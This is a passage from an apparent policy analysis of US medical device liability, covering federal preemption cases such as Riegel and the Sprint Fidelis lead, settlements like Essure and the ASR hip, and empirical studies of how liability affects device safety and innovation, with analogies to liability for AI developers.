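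The learned intermediary doctrine makes the patient's position worse. *Riegel* blocks a claim that Medtronic should have told doctors more than the approved label did, because that would require an extra warning. Arizona law blocks a claim that Medtronic should have told the FDA, because the doctrine covers warnings to doctors, not to regulators.

### The Sprint Fidelis heart lead

The Sprint Fidelis lead shows how hard it is in practice for patients to sue over an approved device. A lead is a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart so that the device can detect a dangerous rhythm and deliver a shock. If the wire fractures, the patient may get unnecessary shocks or fail to get one she needs.

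The FDA approved Medtronic's original lead system in 1993 and then a series of thinner versions, each as a supplement to the earlier approval. It approved the Sprint Fidelis in June 2004. Robert Hauser, a doctor at the Minneapolis Heart Institute, and his colleagues investigated patients' complaints and found that the Sprint Fidelis fractured more often than other leads. They told Medtronic and the FDA.

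Judge Loken (2010), in *In re Medtronic*, describes what happened next, taking the patients' allegations as true. Medtronic wrote to doctors suggesting that poor surgical technique might explain the failures. In May 2007 it asked the FDA to approve changes to the lead's design and manufacture, without mentioning the high failure rate. The FDA approved the new version in July, but Medtronic kept selling leads it had already made. It filed 120 overdue injury reports in September, stopped sales in early October and announced a recall on October 15.

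By then doctors had implanted the lead in an estimated 268,000 patients, according to MedCity News, which also reported that the leads were implicated in more than 100 deaths. Medtronic acknowledged only 13 deaths in which the leads were a possible or likely factor.

Patients across the country sued, and a federal judge in Minnesota handled the cases together. He dismissed the roughly 1,200 cases in January 2009, according to MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009). The Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal in October 2010.

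| What the patients alleged | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|
| Medtronic should have warned of known defects | State law would be requiring more warnings than the FDA did |
| Medtronic kept selling the old version after the FDA approved the new one | The FDA had not forbidden it |
| Medtronic reported injuries to the FDA late | Only the federal government can enforce that duty |
| The design was dangerous | The claim challenged the FDA's own weighing of risks and benefits |
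| The welds were unreliable | The patients identified no specific FDA requirement that Medtronic had broken |
| Medtronic broke its promise that the lead was safe | A jury would have had to contradict the FDA |

Loken rejected the warning claim even assuming Medtronic was free to add warnings, because a state that requires a precaution federal law only permits is still adding a requirement.

The claim over the old stock matters most for incentives. Suppose a maker would lose $6 million by scrapping its old leads, and selling them would cause $10 million of harm. The maker will scrap them if it expects to pay for all the harm, but it saves money by selling them if it expects to pay for less than 60%. Preemption can push that share close to zero. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it has a safer model ready but customers are still paying for the old one.

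Judge Melloy dissented on the welding claim. For it to proceed, the patients had to name the specification Medtronic had broken, but the specifications were in confidential files that only Medtronic and the FDA could read in full. The patients' copies, which came from the FDA, had the important parts blacked out. Melloy would have let them see the full files, which he thought would impose almost no burden. The majority accepted that this argument could succeed in another case. But these patients had conceded that the FDA had probably approved the welding method, and they were seeking damages for everyone with the lead, whether or not it had fractured. The majority therefore saw their claim as an attack on the approval itself.

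Melloy had the better argument about incentives. If patients can't see the specifications until they have shown a violation, a maker that secretly departs from them has little to fear from a lawsuit.

### When approved makers still pay

Medtronic still paid the Sprint Fidelis patients under a settlement dated October 8, 2010, a week before the appeal decision, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Medtronic put the amount at $268 million, or about $1,000 for every patient who had received the lead. When it signed, it couldn't be sure of winning the appeal, and the settlement also ended cases in state courts. Preemption doesn't stop shareholders from suing. A Detroit pension fund accused Medtronic of misleading investors about the leads, but it lost because it couldn't show deliberate concealment.

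The largest example is Essure, small metal coils that doctors placed in a woman's fallopian tubes as permanent contraception. The FDA granted it premarket approval (PMA) in 2002. Women later reported chronic pain, and some said the coils had pierced an organ. Courts threw out many of their claims but let others proceed, including claims that the company had failed to report complaints to the FDA. Bayer, which had bought the original maker, stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of 2018. In August 2020 it announced it would pay about $1.6 billion to settle roughly 90% of nearly 39,000 claims, without admitting fault. That averages about $46,000 per settled claim before legal fees.

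So PMA greatly reduces a maker's liability share but doesn't eliminate it. A few surviving claims can be expensive when tens of thousands of people have the device, because the maker can't be sure that every court will reject them. But a settlement of this kind depends on having many patients whose lawyers can find a parallel claim. A patient with a rare injury from a less common device has much less bargaining power.

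### Which route do AI devices take?

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The FDA's list had 1,614 of them on September 5, 2026, according to a tabulation by IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) had 510(k) clearance and 21 (1.3%) had PMA. The other 40 came through De Novo classification, a route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no older equivalent. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a separate study of devices listed through 2025, which found the same share for 510(k) (1,376 of 1,430).

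The makers of these devices seldom get the protection Medtronic had in *Riegel*, because *Lohr* still governs 510(k) clearance. But if the FDA has written a specific rule for one type of device, a claim that would add to the rule can fail even without PMA. In 1997, for example, a federal appeals court blocked a claim over tampon warnings because FDA regulations dictated the warning about toxic shock. De Novo devices usually come with special controls written for their type, so their makers have a better argument than most, but only on the points those controls cover.

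The reasoning in *Lohr* applies well to AI devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. It found that only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Some devices don't need such a trial. For example, a tool that measures an organ on a scan can be checked against a radiologist's measurements. But for most of these devices, nobody has shown that patients do better, so a jury verdict against the manufacturer wouldn't contradict any finding that they do.

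Frontier models are even less likely to have this protection. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. In a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, the FDA was still asking how it should review such devices. Software that qualifies for the decision-support exemption gets no FDA review, so this clause does not preempt lawsuits over it.

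### Should approval replace lawsuits?

Scalia's main policy argument in *Riegel* was that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved. Suppose an approved heart device saves 100 people and kills 10, while a less risky version would save 80 and kill 2. The approved device saves a net 90 lives rather than 78, but only the families of the 10 who died will be in court. The FDA does weigh risks against benefits this way, and once authorized a heart pump for children although fewer than half of those who used it survived, because the alternatives were so poor.

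In most states a jury in a design case has to weigh the design's benefits, and the maker can call experts to describe them, so Scalia overstated the point when he wrote that a jury "is not concerned with" those benefits. But sympathy and hindsight probably do favour the injured patient, and juries in different states can reach different answers about the same device. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012) lists two further arguments for preemption, that a single national standard is easier to follow and that fear of lawsuits may delay useful devices.

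Critics reply that approval reflects only what the FDA knew at the time. When it approved the Sprint Fidelis in 2004, nobody had tracked large numbers of patients with the lead over several years. The agency also depends on the maker for most of its information, and outsiders can't challenge a PMA application because they can't see it. A former chief counsel of the FDA, whom Ginsburg quotes, wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough review may miss a device's problems, and that lawsuits gave patients a separate layer of protection. The FDA held that view for years before reversing it in 2004.

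The two Medtronic cases give only limited support to another argument critics make, that lawsuits uncover dangers regulators miss. An FDA inspection exposed the problem with the pain pump, and a hospital doctor exposed the one with the heart lead. In both cases, Medtronic allegedly knew before the FDA did. The threat of a lawsuit would have helped mainly by giving the company a reason to disclose the problems sooner.

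Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) offers a way to choose between liability and regulation. Regulators' limited knowledge of the risks is a reason to rely on liability, which can also be cheaper to run because courts act only after someone is hurt. The case for regulation is stronger when a company might be unable to pay or might never be sued. Most risky activities give some reason for each, so Shavell favours using both.

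The case for regulation is strong before a device goes on sale, because the maker has every reason to be optimistic about its own product and the FDA can insist on trials that no lawsuit would produce in time. After a few years of sales, the maker has the complaints and returned devices, while the FDA depends on what the maker reports. Liability has the advantage at that stage, but *Riegel* removes most of it.

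Shavell also argues that following the rules should not by itself protect a company from liability. If it did, no company would do more than the rules require, although some should, because their products pose unusual risks or because they can prevent harm at unusually low cost. Suppose the maker of a PMA device finds that a $1 million redesign would prevent $3 million of harm. Without preemption, and with a liability share of 1, the redesign saves the maker a net $2 million. With preemption, the maker pays for the redesign and a new FDA application, and saves little or nothing in damages. Supporters of preemption answer that competition will force the maker to improve the device anyway. It may, if surgeons can tell which device is safer, but with the Sprint Fidelis they couldn't tell until Hauser had counted the fractures.

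Some options fall between full preemption and none. Ginsburg noted that most states let a jury treat FDA approval as evidence of due care, but not as decisive. New Jersey went further in *Perez*, with a presumption in favor of makers that follow the FDA's advertising rules. A similar presumption for PMA devices, with the same exceptions, would protect the FDA's original judgment and still punish a maker that kept quiet about what it learned after approval.

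### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The Supreme Court has since moved further towards preemption. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's maker, Monsanto, had not put a cancer warning on the label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning.

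On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that federal law blocked the claim. The pesticide statute has a preemption clause much like the one for devices, and Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, called *Riegel* "dispositive". If the FDA's approval of a device creates a federal requirement, so does the EPA's approval of a label.

Durnell raised the critics' main objection, that evidence of danger may appear after approval. Kavanaugh answered that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm or face penalties, that the EPA can demand more data or a new label, and that anyone can petition the agency and go to court if it refuses. That answer is fair when the agency has studied the evidence, as the EPA had with Roundup, but weaker when only the manufacturer knows about the danger, as Medtronic allegedly did with the pain pump.

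Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the statute itself allows for mistakes in the EPA's approvals. In 2000 the EPA fined Monsanto over a Roundup product whose approved label didn't warn that the product could leak. Jackson reasoned that if an approved label can break federal law, a state should be able to enforce the same standard. She also thought lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to track injuries and update their warnings.

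The decision strengthens *Riegel*, and Kavanaugh noted that several other federal statutes have similar clauses. But the pesticide clause covers only labelling and packaging, while the device clause also covers design, so people can still sue on the claim that a pesticide's formula is too dangerous. The Court also left in place a 2005 decision that let farmers sue over a label's claims about how well a pesticide worked, because the EPA hadn't reviewed those claims. In both *Riegel* and *Durnell*, Congress had written the preemption clause. It would probably have to write one for AI models before approval of a model could block lawsuits in the same way.

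## What happened to device safety when lawsuits rose or were barred?

Nobody appears to have measured whether devices with premarket approval (PMA) injured more patients after *Riegel* blocked most lawsuits over them in 2008. Researchers have instead studied how makers and doctors behaved as the risk of a lawsuit rose or fell. On the whole, more liability seems to have pushed makers towards safer devices. But most of the evidence is approvals, patents and injury reports, which are poor measures of how often devices injure patients.

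### More approvals after *Riegel*

*Riegel* made PMA more valuable to makers. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) treats the ruling as a surprise and compares FDA approvals from 1997 to 2015 in high-risk and low-risk device categories. PMA approvals rose more in the high-risk categories, where makers had more to fear from lawsuits. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that changed approvals in both alike, such as a bigger FDA budget.

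The cost of PMA helps explain the pattern. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, which put the average cost of the FDA process at $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a PMA device. If a maker could choose either route, and PMA would cut the share of harm it is liable for from 0.6 to 0.05, then spending the extra $51 million would save it money only if the device's expected harm exceeded about $93 million. The maker of a safer device would do better to choose 510(k).

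The rise in approvals could have helped or harmed patients. Makers may have launched risky devices that they would have held back if patients could still sue. Or they may have run clinical trials on devices that they would otherwise have brought to market with a 510(k) comparison to an older product. A count of approvals looks the same in both cases. The FDA can also order a whole category of older devices to move from 510(k) to PMA. If it did this more often for high-risk categories after 2008, those orders caused some of the rise, not the change in patients' ability to sue.

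Gentry and McMichael found that doctors reacted too, cutting their use of PMA devices more in states without tort reform (laws that limit what injured people can recover). A patient who can't sue the maker has more reason to sue the doctor, and a doctor in a state without such limits has more to lose. This is some of the best evidence that preemption shifts liability from makers to doctors instead of just removing it. It doesn't show that patients ended up safer, because a cautious doctor may avoid a device that was the patient's best option.

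Neither result measures injuries. Recalls are a closer measure, and they are common among PMA devices. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved through PMA between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had been recalled.

A lower rate for 510(k) devices wouldn't show that lawsuits had made them safer. PMA devices are inherently more dangerous: 72% of those 193 were implants, and 31% supported or sustained life. The FDA also watches them more closely after approval, so it is more likely to hear about faults. And a recall can be a sign of care, since a maker that recalls a device after ten complaints protects more patients than one that waits for a thousand. Isolating the effect of liability requires comparing similar devices as the risk of a lawsuit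 changes.

### New products stall during lawsuits

Galasso and Luo made such a comparison in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a 2024 working paper that the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* published in 2026. In the working paper, they used data on 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. For each maker and each type of device it sold, they recorded whether, in a given year, the maker had applied to the FDA to sell a new device and whether it was facing a mass lawsuit over that type. They counted only suits that the federal courts had brought together before one judge, as the courts did with the Sprint Fidelis cases. There were 37 such groups, containing about 215,000 individual cases against 16 of the makers.

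In years without a lawsuit, these makers had a 37% chance of submitting at least one new device of the type that patients sued over. During a lawsuit, that chance fell by about 15 percentage points, a relative drop of roughly 40%. The typical mass lawsuit lasted about seven years, and submissions returned to normal around the second year after it ended.

The decline was mostly limited to the type of device in dispute. Rival makers of that type also submitted fewer new devices, a fall of about 6 percentage points. Defendants submitted slightly more new devices in other parts of the same medical specialty. Their patent filings on the disputed technology didn't fall, so they seem to have kept inventing even though they submitted fewer new devices of that type.

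Submissions dropped quickly and stayed down until the lawsuit ended, whether it was short or long. If the drop were due to the years it takes to develop a safer device, submissions should have recovered after a certain number of years, even if the lawsuit was still going. Whether the maker won or lost made no statistically significant difference.

Galasso and Luo suspect that makers delay redesigns because a redesign could be used as evidence against them in pending suits. People in the industry told them they worry about this. States differ on whether a jury may hear about a later redesign, and even where it can't be used to prove a defect, patients' lawyers may be able to introduce it for another purpose. Suppose a redesign would save a maker $2 million in damages on future sales, but launching it would raise the chance of losing $50 million in pending suits by 10 percentage points. That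 adds $5 million to the maker's expected costs, more than the redesign saves, so the maker will keep selling the old version until the suits are over.

A frontier developer could face the same choice over a model that gives dangerous medical answers. It can often change a model in days, so the gap between what it could do and what its lawyers advise could be even wider than for an implant maker. Courts could refuse to let juries hear about later fixes, or they could finish cases faster. Either remedy would help without reducing the developer's liability for the original harm. Galasso and Luo favour shortening proceedings, for example by setting a fixed time limit for the pretrial stage.

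After *Riegel*, suits over PMA devices became less common relative to suits over high-risk 510(k) devices, and the remaining suits no longer slowed the introduction of new products. Galasso and Luo think this is because the surviving claims are more often about manufacturing problems, which a maker can fix without changing the device's design.

### Fewer severe reports, but from how many patients?

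Devices launched during a lawsuit had roughly three-quarters fewer reports of death and injury than Galasso and Luo's comparison would predict. For devices launched after the lawsuit, the estimated drop is over 95%, although that figure is very imprecise. Better engineering alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

The obvious alternative explanation is that fewer patients received the devices. Galasso and Luo had no usage data, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation. Suppose surgeons put one model of artificial hip into 10,000 patients and it seriously injures 200. After a wave of lawsuits, they put the next model into only 2,000 patients and it seriously injures 60. Serious injuries have fallen by 70%, but the risk to each patient has risen from 2% to 3%.

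Galasso and Luo also looked at severe reports as a share of all reports, including those about malfunctions that hurt nobody, because a drop in a device's popularity alone should reduce both numbers together and leave the share unchanged. The share fell by 21 percentage points for devices launched during a lawsuit and by 47 points for those launched afterwards.

This is better evidence, but the share of reports that are severe can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. A maker being sued may start reporting every minor fault. If its reports of harmless malfunctions rise from 60 to 160 while injuries stay at 40, the severe share drops from 40% to 20%. Doctors may also stop using a disputed type of device on their sickest patients, who are the most likely to be badly hurt when a device fails.

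Patents don't depend on device usage. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of about 114,000 patents for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure", and classed 6.6% of the patents as related to safety. In the affected technologies, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points during a lawsuit and returned to its earlier level once the lawsuit ended.

Makers did more safety research while patients were suing them, and negligence law alone does little to reward such research. The increase was small and temporary, though one invention can improve several later generations of a product. Searching patents for keywords is also a crude test, because a company being sued might describe the same invention differently and a patented invention may never become a product.

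### Simple devices that lost a legal defence

The most direct evidence that liability improves safety comes from low-risk devices such as ventilator tubing. In 1996 and 1998, the FDA moved many types of low-risk device from Class II to Class I, so their makers no longer needed 510(k) clearance. Clearance had often helped makers defeat injury claims in the 1990s, so, as Rogers points out, the change freed them from review but also removed a defence in court. If review had been keeping patients safe, injuries should have risen after the change.

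For devices whose rules changed, reported hospitalizations per year fell by 61% to 71% compared with similar devices whose rules hadn't. Deaths fell by an estimated 40% to 70%, but that result is only suggestive because they had averaged just 0.2 a year for each type of device. The chance that a device type had at least one patent stressing safety in a given year roughly doubled.

Rogers gives two reasons for crediting liability with the improvement. First, large companies made most of it. Lawsuits threaten small companies less because they can escape a judgment that exceeds their assets by going bankrupt, and bankruptcies did become more common among small companies facing injury claims. Second, hospitalizations, deaths and recalls hardly changed after the FDA exempted more than 200 further device types from 510(k) in 2015, even though new competitors entered the market in larger numbers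 than in the 1990s. Liability hardly changed either, because by then clearance gave most makers of these devices little protection in court.

The 2015 comparison separates two possible causes of safer products, competition and liability, that usually increase together. Lighter regulation brings in competitors, and competition alone might improve safety. In 2015, competition increased without an increase in liability, and there was no sign of safer products.

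Rogers could also partly account for how often the devices were used. For 15 of the device types, insurance claims show how many procedures used them each year. Serious reports per procedure fell at least as much as the raw counts did. Recalls, which depend less on usage, were about half the expected level starting around seven years after the change.

It isn't clear how much protection the second group of makers still had to lose in 1998, because the Supreme Court had already weakened the 510(k) defence in *Lohr* in June 1996. The rise in liability may have come partly from the Court and partly from the FDA. Makers' injury reports also entered the FDA's main public database in 1996, which makes comparisons of reports from before and after that year less reliable. Rogers checked reports from hospitals and other sources separately, and those fell too.

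Rogers also examined 12 riskier device types, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Their makers no longer faced the strictest review but, by Rogers's account, kept much of their legal protection. Patents and new products increased sharply. Serious injury reports showed no consistent change, although hospitalizations may have risen. This fits the idea that liability explains the results for the simpler devices, but 12 types are too few to support a firm conclusion.

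Rogers found that safety improved more for older types of device, whose faults people had had time to learn. Among the simple devices, the estimated effect on safety was favourable only for types that had existed for at least about 63 years. That figure is rough and does not apply directly to AI models. But lawsuits may be a better substitute for review when a maker already knows how its product fails, and frontier AI developers are still learning how their models fail.

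### When doctors face less liability

Makers may also care about safety because doctors are afraid of malpractice suits. Galasso and Luo (2017) tested this in *Tort Reform and Innovation* by comparing patents from 1985 to 2005 in states with and without laws that limit the liability of doctors and other health-care providers. They describe this comparison in *Physician liability and medical innovation*. Many of these laws cap damages for pain and suffering, which make up much of a typical award.

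A doctor who fears lawsuits may avoid new devices because nobody knows their risks yet. But the same doctor may be keen to buy a device that makes an injury less likely, such as a better monitor for patients under anaesthetic. Protecting doctors from lawsuits should therefore lead to more invention if the first effect is stronger, and less if the second is.

Patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower with a cap on damages in force, according to *Tort reform innovation*, the researchers' own summary, published by the Cato Institute. The fall was largest in the medical fields where doctors were most likely to be sued, which supports the idea that fear of lawsuits had been driving demand for new instruments. The caps didn't seem to affect the number of inventions of the highest or lowest quality.

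The study assigned each patent to the state where its inventor lived. Device companies sell across the country, so a cap in one state shouldn't greatly change what companies there invent. The result makes more sense if inventors respond to doctors nearby, or are doctors themselves. Rogers notes that practising doctors come up with a significant share of device inventions.

Of the evidence on devices, Galasso and Luo's result comes closest to testing the case for the RISE Act, which is that professionals who still face malpractice claims will demand reliable AI models. The result suggests that such demand is real and can influence the companies that make the tools, but that it would be weaker in states that cap malpractice damages. In those states, the developer and the doctor could both have little to lose if a model's bad answer harms a patient.

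Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance premiums in the 1980s tended to spend more on research and development, except that the relationship reversed where liability costs were very high. Galasso and Luo cite the study as evidence against the common belief that liability simply discourages innovation. It is weak evidence about cause, because companies with complicated and risky products would need more research and more insurance anyway. Still, the reversal suggests that an AI developer facing damages far beyond its profits may withdraw a product it could have improved.

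### The injury reports that lawyers couldn't see

A patient can sue only if she or her lawyer suspects that the device harmed her. An FDA programme that ran from 1999 to 2019 was an unintended test of how much this matters.

The FDA normally puts device makers' injury and malfunction reports in a public database, which plaintiffs' lawyers search for possible cases. In the 1990s, the FDA received thousands of reports a month and had about 15 people to read them, so it let some makers send summaries every three months. The summaries didn't fit the public database's format, so the FDA kept them in a separate, unpublished database.

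The programme began with 12 types of device and grew to about 100. By the time it ended, its hidden database held 5.8 million reports, about 39% of which involved an injury or death. Over the same years, the public database collected 8.2 million reports on more than 4,000 types of device. Kaiser Health News exposed the programme in March 2019. Few people outside the FDA and the participating companies had known about it, and a former head of the FDA said he had never heard of it.

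Galasso and Luo compared both sets of reports with later lawsuits. The more public reports a device had, the more likely its maker was to face a mass lawsuit, but additional hidden reports made no difference. The result held when they left out the original 12 device types, whose problems the FDA had considered already well known.

The researchers found little sign that makers used the programme to hide their most serious problems. Makers sent fewer summaries when a device had many serious injuries, and industry insiders said the programme appealed to makers because it reduced paperwork. The makers' motive did not change the effect on patients.

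This kind of secrecy directly lowers the liability share. In the medical AI example, the share was 0.4 when half of the injured patients sued. If only one in ten learns enough to sue, the share falls to 0.08. The $2 million of testing would then not pay for itself even under negligence, so the developer would no longer have a legal reason to test, even though the law hasn't changed.

Complaints about an AI model go mainly to its developer or to the company whose app runs on it, and outsiders usually can't search them. A public record of serious incidents might therefore improve developers' safety incentives as much as changing the liability rule would. It could also backfire if companies looked less hard for problems in response. For devices, American law tries to limit this risk by generally keeping makers' mandatory reports out of evidence in civil suits. A lawyer can use the database of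 reports to find a case but has to prove it with other evidence.

The hidden database also gave Galasso and Luo a way to check their main result. A failing product might cause both a lawsuit and a pause in new launches, in which case the lawsuit wouldn't have caused the pause. Public access to reports and the *Riegel* ruling both affect the chance of a lawsuit but shouldn't otherwise affect a maker's plans. Using only the variation in lawsuits from these two sources, Galasso and Luo still found that lawsuits reduced new submissions. However, the estimated falls were about 110 to 350 percentage points, and a probability can't fall by more than 100, so the check supports the direction of the effect but isn't useful for estimating its size.

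### The ASR hip

Even a maker with no preemption defence can leave a dangerous device on sale for years. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, began selling the ASR XL artificial hip in the United States in 2005. Its metal ball and socket could shed particles as they rubbed together, damaging the surrounding muscle and bone, and many patients needed a second operation to replace the implant. The FDA had cleared the hip through 510(k), so patients could sue under *Lohr*.

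Surgeons had complained to DePuy about the design well before it acted. According to internal documents that came out at the first American trial, the company considered redesigning the socket but dropped the plan. In December 2009 it withdrew the implant in Australia, where a national registry of joint replacements had recorded unusually many repeat operations. It kept the hip on sale elsewhere for another eight months.

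DePuy recalled its ASR hips worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed a second operation within five years. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips, roughly 37,000 of them in the United States. In 2011, an internal DePuy analysis estimated that nearly 40% would fail within five years.

In March 2013 a Los Angeles jury awarded one patient $8.3 million. That November DePuy agreed, without admitting fault, to pay about $2.5 billion to settle with some 8,000 Americans who had already had its hip implant removed.

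The $2.5 billion comes to about $68,000 for each American who received the hip. Medtronic's settlement over the Sprint Fidelis heart lead, a PMA device, came to about $1,000 for each recipient. Preemption probably explains a good part of the difference, but not all of it, because the hips failed much more often than the leads.

The prospect of paying that much evidently didn't make DePuy act in time. One possible reason is that payment was years away. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a $2.5 billion bill due in eight years like $1.2 billion today, which has the same effect as cutting its liability share by more than half. The managers who decide to keep selling may also have left before the bill is due. And in 2005 nobody at DePuy could have known how large the bill would be.

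AI developers replace their models far more often than DePuy replaced its hip implant designs. If lawsuits over a model take seven or eight years, a developer could retire it and release many newer versions before paying any damages. The damages would still reduce the company's profits, but they would have less influence on its next release.

### Safer devices, or only fewer of them?

A fall in new products is weak evidence about safety, because delaying a product harms patients if it is better than those on sale and benefits them if it is worse. Galasso and Luo's results are consistent with some harm and some benefit. Devices released during lawsuits had fewer severe reports, but makers seem to have shelved some redesigns until the lawsuits ended.

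Rogers gives the strongest evidence that liability itself makes devices safer, because injuries fell when liability rose and didn't fall when only regulation changed. But that evidence is about simple products that had been in use for decades. For complicated implants, which are a better comparison for frontier AI, the evidence of improvement rests mainly on reports from an unknown number of patients. Researchers have shown that makers and doctors responded when lawsuits were barred, but not whether patients were hurt more often. The device record therefore supports the cost model's prediction that a higher liability share leads to more safety, but it can't be used to estimate how much more.

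The two joint registries identified the ASR hip's problems because they counted every operation as well as every failure. AI developers can do this more easily than most device makers because their servers process each query and can record it. If they published serious incidents along with the number of medical questions their models had answered, anyone could tell whether a new version was safer than the last. Developers would still have to find the incidents, because a log shows what the model told a doctor but not what happened to the patient.

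## What happens when liability reaches the supplier of a general-purpose component?

Lawsuits over the ASR hip and the Sprint Fidelis lead targeted the companies that designed those devices. A frontier developer whose model runs inside another company's medical app is more like a company selling the plastic for an implant. In the early 1990s, American patients sued several such suppliers. The suppliers won nearly every case, and many then stopped selling to implant makers.

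### Vitek and DuPont

Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the temporomandibular joint (TMJ), which connects the jaw to the skull. Its implant contained Teflon, a plastic made by DuPont. The FDA allowed the implant onto the market in 1983, and surgeons quickly adopted it. After several years, surgeons began to find that the implants were fragmenting and the bone around them was wasting away. A spokesman for the surgeons' association told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the material was too soft for bone to work against.

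In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting more of the devices, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy. Its settlement fund held $22 million for 2,300 claimants, or less than $10,000 each. DuPont had far more money, so patients sued DuPont. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits by 1,605 patients and spouses in more than 40 states. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the product.

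Since the 1950s, DuPont had told implant makers that it did not make its materials for medical use and that the makers must rely on their own medical judgment. It often also cited research on harmful reactions to finished implants. The law mostly favored DuPont, though The Gray Sheet's *DuPont* reports that an Oregon court ordered the company to pay one patient $468,000 for failing to warn, and that it planned to appeal. Galasso and Luo report that DuPont eventually won every case that went to trial, so the award presumably didn't survive. Winning still took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

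### Why the suppliers left

That legal bill averages about $4 million a year. Speaking for the device industry, Benson (1994), in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Regulation and Government Information*, put the permanent-implant market for three DuPont materials, including Teflon, at $600,000. The total market for those materials was $10.5 billion.

In January 1993 DuPont told customers that it would phase out sales of materials for permanent implants within about a year, blaming "unpredictable and excessive costs". Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also withdrew. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Some chip makers also refused to supply parts for implants.

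Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why a supplier might leave the implant market instead of raising its price. Suppose the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of plastic is $1, and the makers' maximum prices are spread evenly between zero and $1. If the plastic costs nothing to make and carries no legal risk, the supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half the implant makers buy. If each unit also brings an expected legal cost of *l* dollars, the most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2 dollars. At *l* = 0.6, the price is 80 cents and only a fifth of the makers buy. Once *l* reaches 1, the supplier can't make a profit at any price, so it leaves. If its other markets are a thousand times as large, leaving costs it about 0.1% of its profit.

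A contract could have shifted the risk back to the implant makers. Suppliers that stayed often demanded an indemnity (a promise to reimburse them for claims) and proof that the implant maker had the insurance or assets to honour it. Benson said these agreements would cost millions of dollars, which small companies couldn't afford.

### Fewer implant patents, but no fewer polymer patents

Galasso and Luo published their study as *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). To measure changes in invention, they compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They classified a patent category as implants if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, where most of the failures and lawsuits had occurred, so the results cover products such as heart valves and artificial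 knees.

This is a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that without the lawsuits, the gap between the two groups would have stayed as it was before 1990. The 2019 version of the study gives these averages:

| Patents per category per year, from 1990 | Number |
|---|---|
| Other devices | 2.06 |
| Implants, if the earlier gap of 0.52 had continued | 1.54 |
| Implants, actual | 0.98 |

Implant patenting was therefore 36% lower than expected. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the shortfall grew steadily afterwards. It affected both frequently and rarely cited patents, and firms of all sizes, though the six largest were affected least. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants also fell by roughly half relative to other high-risk devices.

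Implant makers may have feared lawsuits of their own, or patients may have lost confidence in implants. Several findings suggest that supply mattered too. American inventors cut back much more than foreign inventors, who had easier access to foreign suppliers but faced the same American courts when they sold in the United States. Hospital data showed no significant drop in implant operations. In the online appendix, the decline was larger for implants that relied heavily on polymers, although classifying implants this way was difficult.

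Implant patenting began to fall in 1990, but DuPont kept supplying its existing customers until January 1994. So an actual shortage can't explain the early decline, though inventors may have expected one.

Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall detectably, even at DuPont. The suppliers had been inventing for their large markets, which hadn't changed. Innovation fell among the suppliers' customers, even though the lawsuits targeted the suppliers.

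Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure doesn't fully count any injuries avoided because a bad implant never reached the market. Existing products fared better than the industry had feared. The FDA said in a letter printed in the record of the House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1997* (1997) hearing that other companies had replaced Dow Corning's silicone and that there had been no shortage of critical products. Both findings can be true, since a company that spends its research budget on replacing a material in an old implant has less left to develop a new one.

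### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, which protects suppliers of raw materials and components for implants from injury claims. It mainly covers devices meant to stay in the body for at least 30 days. A supplier can still be liable in three situations:

- It is the implant's manufacturer, which normally means that it had to register with the FDA and list the implant there.
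- It sold the finished implant after the manufacturer's initial sale.
- Its material failed to meet the contract or agreed specifications, and this caused the injury.

The first two can also reach a supplier that shares an owner with a manufacturer or seller that can't pay. The Act does not cover claims over the silicone in breast implants.

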